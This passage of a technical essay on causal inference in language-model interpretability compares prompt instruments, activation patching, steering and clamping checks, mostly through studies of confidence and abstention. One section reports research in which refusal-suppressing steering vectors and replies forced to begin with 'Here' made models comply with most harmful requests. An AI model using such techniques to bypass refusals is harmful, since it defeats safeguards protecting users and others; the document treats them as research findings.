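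They scaled this vector to 3% of the typical length of the activations at each layer, multiplied it by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

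Those changes, 38 percentage points up and 21 down, are almost symmetric in log-odds, which allow for the fact that a rate can't fall below zero. The log-odds of the overall abstention rate rose by 1.62 and fell by 1.65, as we would expect if the direction has a roughly constant effect over the range tested.

The steering was also modest. The largest change was 6% of an activation's length, which leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to the original. In the earlier study of how Gemma 3 states its confidence, natural activations at the same position usually had a similarity of at least 0.997 to one another. The size of the changes therefore gives little reason to suspect that the steered activations are unnatural, although the two studies used different prompts and a small change can still go in an unusual direction.

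There was also little sign that steering caused general damage to Gemma. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 59.2% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 53.7% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Some decline is expected, because the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93% and the extra questions were probably harder.

The slope is harder to compare with a Wald ratio because a steering strength of 1 means 3% of the activations' length, not the difference between a typical high-confidence question and a typical low-confidence one. To compare them, a researcher would have to express steering strength in the same units as a prompt's effect on the feature.

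### Confidence measured too late

The threshold instruction in phase 4 affects the rule for using confidence, so it fails as an instrument for confidence itself. Phase 4 also shows how a researcher could miss this failure.

Kumaran and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's responses by the stated threshold and by its confidence in phase 1. Abstention correlated at 0.63 with the threshold and −0.69 with confidence. They then replaced phase 1 confidence with the highest probability GPT-4o gave to a real answer in phase 4. The correlation with the threshold fell to 0.11, and the one with confidence strengthened to −0.91.

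The phase 4 numbers do not establish exclusion, even though they appear to show that the instruction affects abstention entirely through confidence. The probabilities of the five options sum to one, so a model that has decided to abstain must assign less probability to the real answers. Confidence measured at that point already reflects the decision. A prompt instrument needs a measure of the feature from before the model decides.

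The mediation analysis of the steering experiment has a similar problem. It estimates how much of the effect of steering passes through each of two intermediate variables. One is the net confidence shift, which is the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other is the change in the rule that relates confidence to abstention. Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67.1% of the effect to the confidence shift and 26.2% to the change in the rule.

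The reported figures also allow a Wald ratio, with steering strength as the instrument and the net confidence shift as the supposed cause. One unit of strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 and raised the shift by 0.11, which gives a ratio of about −7.5. In the regression that also included steering strength and the change of rule, the coefficient on the shift was −5.15. The Wald ratio is larger in magnitude because it is calculated as if steering affected abstention only through the confidence shift.

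However, Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the probability of abstaining exceeded that of the best real answer. The net confidence shift is the change in the gap between these two probabilities. Any vector that changed abstention would have to change this gap, even one that acted directly on the abstain option. The 67.1% therefore doesn't show that the vector represents confidence, and the dose-response curve remains the main evidence from phase 3.

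### Steering with the overlap removed

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), a follow-up, tested more directly what a confidence vector contains. It compared two measures of confidence, the calibrated probability of the chosen answer and verbal confidence, which is the model's rating of its own answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model answered each question and rated its confidence before the prompt mentioned abstaining. A later prompt showed it that answer and asked whether to give it to the user or abstain.

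Verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The difference averaged 0.16 across eight models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The calibrated probability did not reliably predict one better than the other. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting the later decision but only 0.66 at predicting correctness.

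Kumaran built a steering vector for each measure from the 100 highest and 100 lowest trials. In layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, the two vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.35 and 0.48, so steering along one would also move the activations along the other. To prevent this, Kumaran removed the overlap:

v⊥ = v − (v · u)u

where v is the verbal confidence vector and u is the answer-probability vector, scaled to length 1. Steering along v⊥ leaves the position along u unchanged. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives an answer-probability vector without the verbal part.

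On 200 other questions, steering towards low verbal confidence along v⊥ raised abstention above baseline. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. Steering along the answer-probability vector also changed abstention after the overlap was removed. Kumaran chose a dose of 12% of the activations' length because it was the smallest that worked reliably. This was twice the largest dose in the Gemma 3 study.

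This control rules out the explanation that the verbal confidence vector affects abstention only because it points partly along the answer-probability vector. The vector may still contain familiarity, caution, or anything else that differed between the high and low trials. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information, because positions along them may still be correlated across texts.

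The vector may not represent confidence in the ordinary sense either. It comes from activations recorded before the prompt mentioned abstaining, which avoids the most obvious flaw in the Gemma 3 vector. But those activations already predicted the decision very well, and Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as mainly a readiness to commit to an answer. If that is right, the experiment shows that a readiness to commit affects whether the model commits, which is less surprising than showing that the model's estimate of being right does.

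Kumaran did not try this control in Gemma 3, the model in the original steering experiment. The two vectors had a similarity of about 0.80 at that model's most relevant layer, so removing the overlap would have discarded about 64% of each vector's squared length, and what remained would have been hard to interpret.

### States that no prompt exactly reproduces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the activations that steering creates. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in its target space.

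Their proof extends a 2025 result by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same activations. Activations are functions of the network's weights. If the network uses smooth components, these functions are real-analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near any point. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is then real-analytic too.

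A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. So if the two prompts give different activations for even one setting of the weights, weights drawn at random have probability zero of making the activations equal. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after a finite number of training steps.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a steered activation on one prompt and a natural activation on another. They prove that the two almost surely differ when the steering vector is random or, as in the confidence studies, a difference between average activations. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

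### How far the theorem reaches

The result is less striking than it sounds, because prompts form a countable set (a finite one, if their length is limited) and activation space is continuous. A random real number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, though some fractions are extremely close to it. Similarly, almost no vector exactly matches the activations that any prompt produces. The same argument applies to a steering push a billion times weaker than usual, which would hardly ever change the model's answer.

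The theorem doesn't establish how far steered states are from natural ones, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. It also doesn't show that the later layers process steered states differently. Nor does it show that steering activates a hidden pathway, since a state can be unreachable without activating one.

Exact equality also depends on numerical precision, which is limited on a real computer. Suppose a model has 2,000 numbers per activation vector and stores each in 16 bits, which allows about 10⁹⁶³³ possible vectors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must produce the same vector at their last token. Nobody is likely to find such a pair, but the example shows that claims about exact equality can depend on treating activations as exact real numbers. Mishra and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover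 rounding, although a model with 4-bit weights behaved similarly in their experiments.

Those experiments used three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona. For each vector, the researchers took ten prompts and looked for other prompts whose activations without steering would match the steered ones.

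One test used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. The algorithm recovered the prompts from natural activations, with a distance to the correct token close to zero. On steered activations, it failed at the first position in every case, and even the nearest token was not close to a match.

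That failure is almost inevitable. At the first position, the algorithm compares the steered activation only with those of single tokens, and the steered activation's distance from the original token's activation is exactly the length of the added vector. When the researchers picked the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt. So the steered activations generally stayed closer to the original ones than to the alternatives the algorithm tried.

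The other test allowed longer prompts. The researchers put between 1 and 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request, which can make a model comply. In Llama, compliance rose at 32 and 64 examples, but the distance from the steered activations grew with the number of examples and was smallest with none. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance stayed fairly flat or rose slightly.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering work by different mechanisms. They may be right, but distance across the whole activation vector is weak evidence for this. Suppose steering moves an activation by 3 along the refusal direction. A long prefix also moves it by 3 along that direction, and by 4 in perpendicular directions because the text is different. The prefix state is 4 away from the steered state, while the untouched state is 3 away. The prefix therefore looks like a worse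 match than no intervention, although it moves the activation the same distance along the refusal direction as steering does. Comparing positions along that direction would be more informative.

A simpler experiment better supports their practical warning that success with steering does not imply success with prompts. When they steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it complied with 99% of 572 harmful requests. When they instead forced its reply to begin with "Here", it complied with 93%. A version trained to resist harmful changes to its activations still complied with 91% under steering, but with none when its reply was forced to begin with "Here". Another prompt might have worked, but steering did not predict the effect of this one.

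### What injectivity means for prompt instruments

Injectivity also limits what researchers can conclude from a prompt instrument. The relevant and irrelevant sentences almost surely produce different activations at every token from the first changed word onwards, and most of those activations belong to R. Researchers therefore cannot claim that the sentence changed confidence without changing anything else in the layer.

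The exclusion restriction could still hold exactly if none of the other differences affected the later layers, or if their effects cancelled out, but there is no reason to expect either. In practice, the most one can claim is that the side effects are negligible. To keep the error in the Wald ratio below 0.05, the average side effect on the log-odds has to be below 0.1 if the sentence raises confidence by 2 units, and below 0.02 if it raises confidence by only 0.4.

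Injectivity does not rule out prompt instruments any more than non-surjectivity rules out steering. Both theorems are about whether activations are exactly equal, but the quality of the evidence depends on how large the differences are and whether later layers respond to them.

### How reliably steering works

An average dose-response curve may not show large differences between inputs. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering usually worked on average, but its effect varied between questions. Earlier research that Braun cites had found that steering sometimes pushed the answer the wrong way.

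Steering worked more reliably when the pairs of prompts used to build the vector all changed the activations in similar directions, and when activations for and against the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the amount of variation may differ in current models, but researchers can check both conditions before they steer.

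An average causal effect can be correct even when the effect varies between questions. If steering adds 1.5 to the log-odds on half of the questions and subtracts 0.5 on the rest, the average effect is 0.5, but a claim that the feature promotes the behaviour is wrong for half of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between dose and abstention rate, with a correlation of −0.99, using averages over many questions and layers. This does not show that each question responded in the same way.

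Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so it is risky to infer from a vector's success that the model uses exactly that direction. The vectors may share a component that changes the behaviour, while the rest of each vector reflects the prompts used to build it.

### Keeping steered states near natural ones

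Several recent methods try to avoid unnatural states by changing the path that steering takes. The simplest, described in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), rotate an activation towards the desired direction and then restore its original length. This prevents unusually long activations, but the new direction may still be one that no ordinary text produces.

Other methods follow the shape of the natural activations. If a model represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle, for example, these methods move from January to July around the circle, through the months in between. A straight line would instead pass through the centre, which is equally far from every month.

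In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line between two answers. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. In some tasks, unrelated words became more probable than any individual answer near the midpoint of the straight line.

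Distances along the activation curve also matched the model's behaviour better than straight-line distances did before any steering. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how different the output probabilities were for each pair of answers. When the answers were months, these differences had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the curve and 0.53 with straight-line distances. For questions about people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

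*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for activations that represent a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 made the predicted distribution too wide, while steering along the curve of activations moved the mean and roughly preserved the width. A researcher who steered only in a straight line could therefore wrongly conclude that the feature for the mean also controls the width, when the extra width comes from leaving the curve.

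These tasks have a known order, which makes a curve easy to fit. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the surface from activations without labels, which might suit features such as confidence better. It evaluates a path by how much the resulting outputs differ from those the model gives naturally. This check is useful for controlling a model, but steering can produce natural-looking outputs through internal processes the model wouldn't normally use.

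Keeping steered activations near natural states can also make it harder to isolate the effect of one feature. If confidence and familiarity usually rise together in ordinary text, steering along a path that follows natural activations will raise both. The experiment then estimates their combined effect, as an experiment that varies the prompt would. Steering in a straight line along the confidence direction keeps familiarity fixed at that layer, but may produce a combination of the two that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

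## Checking one kind of evidence against another

Prompt instruments, patching and steering depend on different assumptions, so researchers can use one method to look for errors in another. The table compares them for a claim about a single feature.

| | Prompt instrument | Activation patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Effect per unit of the feature, with more weight on contexts where the prompt moves it further | Effect of giving the feature its value from another run | Effect of adding the same amount in every context |
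| Natural states? | Yes, if the prompts are ordinary text | Not guaranteed, but small edits probably stay close | Almost never exactly, but small doses may stay close |
| Main assumption | The prompt affects the output only through the feature | Later layers treat the edited state as they would a natural one | As for patching, and the added vector moves only the intended feature |
| Typical failure | A side effect, such as familiarity, distorts the estimate | A hidden pathway produces the effect | A large dose damages the model or opens a hidden pathway |

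*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes two kinds of experiment on an intermediate cause. If researchers can set the intermediate cause directly, they can use a factorial design, which varies both it and the treatment. Otherwise, they can use an encouragement design, which randomises something meant to shift the intermediate cause. A prompt instrument is an encouragement design, and patching makes a factorial design possible. Researchers can rarely set a person's beliefs directly, but with language models they can use both designs on the same questions.

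### Moving a prompt's effect into another run

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how much of a prompt's effect they could reproduce by editing activations. They gave models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as one asking whether there were people in an image and another asking how many. They recorded the activations at the last input token and fitted a function that turned the first prompt's activations into the second's.

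They then tried the function on new texts and images. They ran the model with the first prompt, replaced the last token's activations at one layer with the function's output, and let the model continue. If the function worked, the model would answer the second question even though it had read only the first.

They compared five classes of function, each more flexible than the one before:

- Translation adds the same vector to every activation vector, as steering does.
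- Rigid transformation with uniform scaling can also rotate or reflect the activations and stretch them all by one factor.
- Rigid transformation with axis-wise scaling can stretch each axis by a different factor.
- Affine transformation allows any linear mixing of the dimensions, plus a shift.
- Nonlinear transformation uses a small neural network.

The experiments covered three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also read images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). Translation explained the largest share of the change in activations and often changed the answers too. Each more flexible class of transformation brought the answers closer to those the model gave when the researchers patched in the second prompt's real activations.

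Cheng and Kriegeskorte plot this recovery layer by layer and don't give one percentage for each class, but their examples give a rough idea. They list LLaVA-OneVision's answers for seven images after moving its activations from detecting people to counting them. Translation matched the count from the second prompt's real activations for four images, both rigid classes for six, and the affine and nonlinear classes for all seven.

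Seven images are too few to rank the classes, and the order was less clear when the first prompt asked for the capital of France. The affine and rigid classes then each matched on five images, and the nonlinear class matched on six. Translation, which adds a fixed vector, made the model answer "two" for nearly every image. It apparently switched the model to counting but did not help it find the right count.

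These results suggest that a steering vector built from the average difference between two prompts reproduces only part of the effect of changing the prompt. They are weaker evidence about exclusion for a feature such as confidence, because the functions changed everything at the last token.

### Effects that bypass the patched position

Cheng and Kriegeskorte point out that even patching in the second prompt's real activations is not equivalent to running the second prompt from the start. The patch changes activations only at the last token, so the other tokens keep their activations from the first prompt.

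Let M now stand for the whole activation vector at the last token of one layer, and R for the other tokens at that layer. The full prompt change gives h(M₁, R₁) and the patch gives h(M₁, R₀). The difference,

h(M₁, R₁) − h(M₁, R₀)

is the effect that bypasses the last token. It exists because later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens, where the wording of the prompt has also changed the activations.

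Suppose the relevant sentence raises the log-odds of answering by 1.4, but patching its last-token activations at one layer into the control run raises them by 1.1. The remaining 0.3 bypassed the last token at that layer. If confidence is a direction in those activations, this 0.3 is part of the side effect g. Other features at the same token may add to g or partly cancel it.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte used the patched run as the upper limit for their fitted functions. Comparing the patched run with an ordinary run of the second prompt would measure the bypass. This would take one more run per question.

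The size of the bypass depends on the layer. After the final layer, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last token's vector, so nothing bypasses it. In the first few layers, that vector contains little information from the rest of the prompt, so most of the effect probably bypasses it. Measuring confidence in a later layer therefore reduces the bypass. But if the layer is too late, the measurement will reflect the decision to abstain, as it did in the last phase of the confidence study. There may be no layer that avoids both problems.

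For answers longer than one token, the bypass can continue while the model writes. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. Changing one neuron's activation just before the answer changed the choice from 17 to 15. Both answers start with 1, and Huang and Liu had removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The effect reached the second digit through stored data that attention reads from earlier tokens. Swapping this data in just two layers accounted for about 68% of the effect. So two runs that have produced the same text so far can still differ internally in ways that affect what comes next.

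### The clamping check

A similar comparison can test exclusion for a single feature. The researcher applies the prompt change, holds the feature at its old value, and measures how much of the change in output remains.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) set an early precedent in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. In one example, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To find how much of an edit's effect bypassed a particular neuron, they made the same edit but kept the neuron at its value from the original sentence.

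For the confidence example, M is once more the position along the confidence direction, and R is the rest of the layer. The check has five steps:

1. Run the question with the irrelevant sentence, and record the confidence M₀ and the log-odds of answering.
2. Run it with the relevant sentence, and record the new confidence M₁ and the new log-odds.
3. Run it with the relevant sentence again, but set confidence back to M₀. Leave the perpendicular directions alone and let the later layers respond normally.
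4. Subtract the log-odds in step 1 from those in step 3. This gives h(M₀, R₁) − h(M₀, R₀).
5. Average the result over all the questions and calculate a confidence interval.

If exclusion holds on average, the average change that remains after clamping should be zero. In the linear example with familiarity, 0.4 of the 1.4 rise in the log-odds remains after clamping. Subtracting it leaves 1.0, which corresponds to the true effect of 0.5 per unit.

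Clamping can separate confidence from familiarity even if familiarity always rises in proportion to confidence, because it resets confidence and leaves familiarity at its new level. Every check that used prompts alone, including the overidentification test, failed in that case.

Two control runs would make the result easier to trust. The first sets confidence to M₁ in the run that already has that value, which tests the software because the output should not change. The second moves the activations the same distance in an unrelated direction, which shows how much an edit of that size disturbs the output in general.

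*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a related crossover design for surveys, adapted from work by Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto. Each person completes one task that measures their intermediate response and another that sets it. The design requires that the first task doesn't affect how people respond to the second, which is a strong assumption when they are interviewed twice in one sitting. The assumption holds for a language model with fixed weights because it retains nothing between separate runs.

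A shift that remains after clamping may still come from confidence, because earlier tokens may also carry information about it that later layers could use. The researcher could clamp confidence at those tokens too, but that would change the definition of M and require more edits.

The later layers must also be allowed to change. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied neurons that affect the output largely by changing the scale of a normalisation step, which rescales the whole activation vector. When that scale was held constant, some of these neurons had only a small fraction of their total effect. A researcher who froze the normalisation could therefore miss most of such a neuron's effect.

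The term "direct effect" has two meanings here. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), it means a component's effect on the output when all other components stay fixed. For Vig and colleagues, it means the part of the text's effect that bypasses the component. The clamping check measures this second effect.

### Does clamping defeat the purpose?

The obvious objection is that the clamped run overwrites activations, which prompt instruments were supposed to avoid. It is a patch, since it combines the old confidence with the new state of everything else. A researcher who trusts it could subtract its log-odds from those of the unclamped run and get the effect of confidence without an instrument.

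The usual reply is that the edit is small. It moves one feature no further than an ordinary sentence did, back to a value the same question had just produced. The experiments with planted pathways found few signs that standard patches cause trouble in unmodified models. The researcher can also clamp confidence halfway between M₀ and M₁, because a hidden pathway that opens at a threshold would probably produce a sudden change between the halfway and full clamps.

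This is only a partial reply, because low confidence with high familiarity may be a rare combination even if the edit is short, and existing detectors often miss unusual combinations.

The check therefore has some of the same risk as patching. But the prompt runs add evidence that patching alone cannot provide, because they measure the total change in output between two natural states. If no effect remains after clamping, resetting confidence has returned the output to its control-run value. A hidden pathway could produce that result only by cancelling a side effect, which is unlikely to happen with many different sentences.

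*Testing Mechanisms* (2024) develops tests of whether a randomised treatment affects an outcome only through a named intermediate variable, without first estimating that variable's effect. These tests suggest a check for prompts that needs no edits. If prompts affect the log-odds only through confidence, two versions of a question that produce the same confidence must also produce the same log-odds. A researcher could write dozens of versions of each question and compare the log-odds of pairs with matching confidence.

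A transformer's log-odds will almost never match exactly, so the average difference is more informative than a yes-or-no test. Matching also favours unusual sentences, such as relevant ones that don't raise confidence.

### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

In a linear network, the total effect of a prompt change equals the direct effect, which remains after clamping confidence, plus the indirect effect, which comes from patching the new confidence into the control run. In a nonlinear network, these two effects may not add up to the total effect.

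In the earlier example where familiarity makes the model rely more on confidence, the sentence raises the log-odds by 1.8. The direct effect is 0.4 and the indirect effect is 1.0, which add up to 1.4. The remaining 0.4 comes from the interaction between confidence and familiarity.

*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) avoids this gap by measuring the indirect effect after the text has changed. In the example, the indirect effect is then 1.8 minus the clamped result of 0.4, or 1.4. The two effects now add up to the total, but only because the definition assigns the whole interaction to confidence. Confidence accounts for 78% of the total under this definition and 56% under the other, so a claim that it "explains" some percentage of the effect is incomplete without the definition used.

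Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total effect, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose confidence adds 1.0 to the log-odds and familiarity adds 0.4, with no interaction. Together they add 1.4, which increases the odds by 306%. Separately, they increase the odds by 172% and 49%, which add up to only 221%.

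Huang and Liu found that effects in Qwen3-4B clearly did not add up. After the edit that changed 17 to 15, they replaced one attention head's output with its value from a run in which they had partly undone the edit. In a separate test, they did the same for the layer's other 31 heads together. Each replacement initially contributed about 0.02 to the log-odds of 7 against 5 as the second digit. By the end of the network, the single head's effect had grown to 0.153 and the other heads' effect to 0.034.

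The difference came from the last two feed-forward networks. Holding both outputs fixed brought the effects to 0.033 and 0.031. For the single head, holding only the earlier network's output fixed reduced the effect by 0.064, and holding only the later one's reduced it by 0.084. If these reductions were additive, holding both outputs fixed would have left an effect of 0.004 instead of 0.033.

Huang and Liu selected this prompt after seeing its answer switch from 17 to 15, and the model was already nearly undecided between the two before the edit. They also used saved activations to calculate the results of holding one output fixed. The numbers may therefore not be typical, but they show that a component's share of an effect can vary.

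### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true effect of confidence in a real model, so agreement between methods can't show that any of them is right. A model with planted pathways would have a known effect to check the methods against. The following is a proposal, and its numbers are predictions.

The researchers would start with a small open model and prompt it to choose between two arbitrary code words, so that it has little built-in bias toward either. They would add a unit, called the feature, that responds to a property of the added sentence and raises the log-odds of one code word by a known amount. They could then add a side route from the sentence to the output, or a hidden pathway that becomes active only when the feature leaves its usual range.

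A second team would estimate the feature's effect without knowing what the first had planted. Suppose the prompt and the patch move the feature by 2 units on average, while steering moves it by 4, which takes it outside its normal range.

| Planted in the model | Wald ratio | Patch, per unit | Steering, per unit | Shift left after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.5 per unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
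| The same, plus a side route worth 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The same effect, plus a hidden pathway worth 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Effect of 1.0 in half of the contexts and 0.2 in the rest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last row is for a prompt that moves the feature by 3 units in the contexts with the larger effect and by 1 unit in the others. The patch copies those changes, so it gives the same weighted average as the prompt.

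The researchers should also test different planted effects, including zero. The sentence may still influence the choice through routes the model learned in training, but when the planted effect rises by 0.5, a sound method's estimate should rise by the same amount. Failing this test would be a strong reason to distrust a method, but passing it would not guarantee success elsewhere, because planted units are simpler than learned features.

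### What disagreement would mean

The table also helps in interpreting results from an unmodified model. If the Wald ratio differs from the patch estimate and a shift remains after clamping, exclusion probably failed. The researcher should then look for sentences with smaller side effects, or report the Wald ratio only as the combined effect of everything the sentence changed.

If the prompt and patch estimates agree but the steering estimate differs, the methods may weight contexts differently. The researcher can check this by measuring the steering effect on each question and weighting it by how far the prompt moved the feature on that question. In the last row of the table, weights of 3 and 1 raise the steering estimate from 0.6 to 0.8, which removes the disagreement.

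An unnatural state is a more likely explanation if the disagreement depends on the size of the edit. In the row with the hidden pathway, steering by 2 units instead of 4 might keep the feature within its ordinary range and bring the estimate back to 0.5. But the model's natural response could also be steeper at high values. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs ordinary prompts that move the feature just as far. If no such prompts exist, the disagreement matters for controlling the model but not for explaining how it handles ordinary text.

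Several problems can occur together, and agreement between the methods can be misleading. All three methods use the same direction for confidence. If that direction also contains a tendency to abstain, as it may in the Gemma steering experiment, the three estimates could agree because they all measure the effect of the same feature, mislabelled as confidence.

### Reporting assumptions and claims

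Readers can check for these problems only if papers state their assumptions. In May 2026, Lin and Liu published two audits of interpretability papers. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section dedicated to its assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five used a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim required.

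The second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. The ten-paper audit is therefore better evidence on this point, although only one person coded it and its papers were not a random sample.

Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what evidence would count against it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty checklists.

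Joshi, Mueller and colleagues focus instead on whether the wording of a claim matches the evidence. They use the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest is association, such as whether confidence predicts abstention. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing confidence changes abstention on average. The highest is the counterfactual, such as whether the model would have answered a particular question if its confidence had been higher. Under their checklist, authors define the quantity they measured, compare the method's rung with the claim's, and list the alternatives they have not ruled out. They also state what they varied to test robustness and where the result applies.

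In their pilot study, 53.5% of claims used language that could suggest a higher rung than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted. A language model made the initial judgements, and seven models agreed only moderately on the rung of each claim. The scheme also treats some words inconsistently. For example, the annotation guide puts "encodes" on the highest rung, while the checklist for authors puts it on the lowest.

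Comparing rungs of the causal ladder would not catch a failure of exclusion, the assumption that the prompt affects abstention only through confidence. Prompt changes, patching and steering are all interventions, so they share the middle rung with the claim that confidence affects abstention. But a prompt experiment intervenes on the text, which may also affect abstention through features other than confidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call this kind of problem an identification gap, and their question about alternatives is the place to report it. Lin and Liu would go further and require authors to address the assumption with evidence or say what would count against it.

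For the confidence example, a report that met both standards would name the layer, token and direction, describe the questions and sentences, and state that the estimate assumes side effects average zero. With the made-up numbers used here, it would give the Wald ratio of 0.7 per unit, the shift of 0.4 that remained after clamping, and the lower estimate of 0.5 that allows for this shift.
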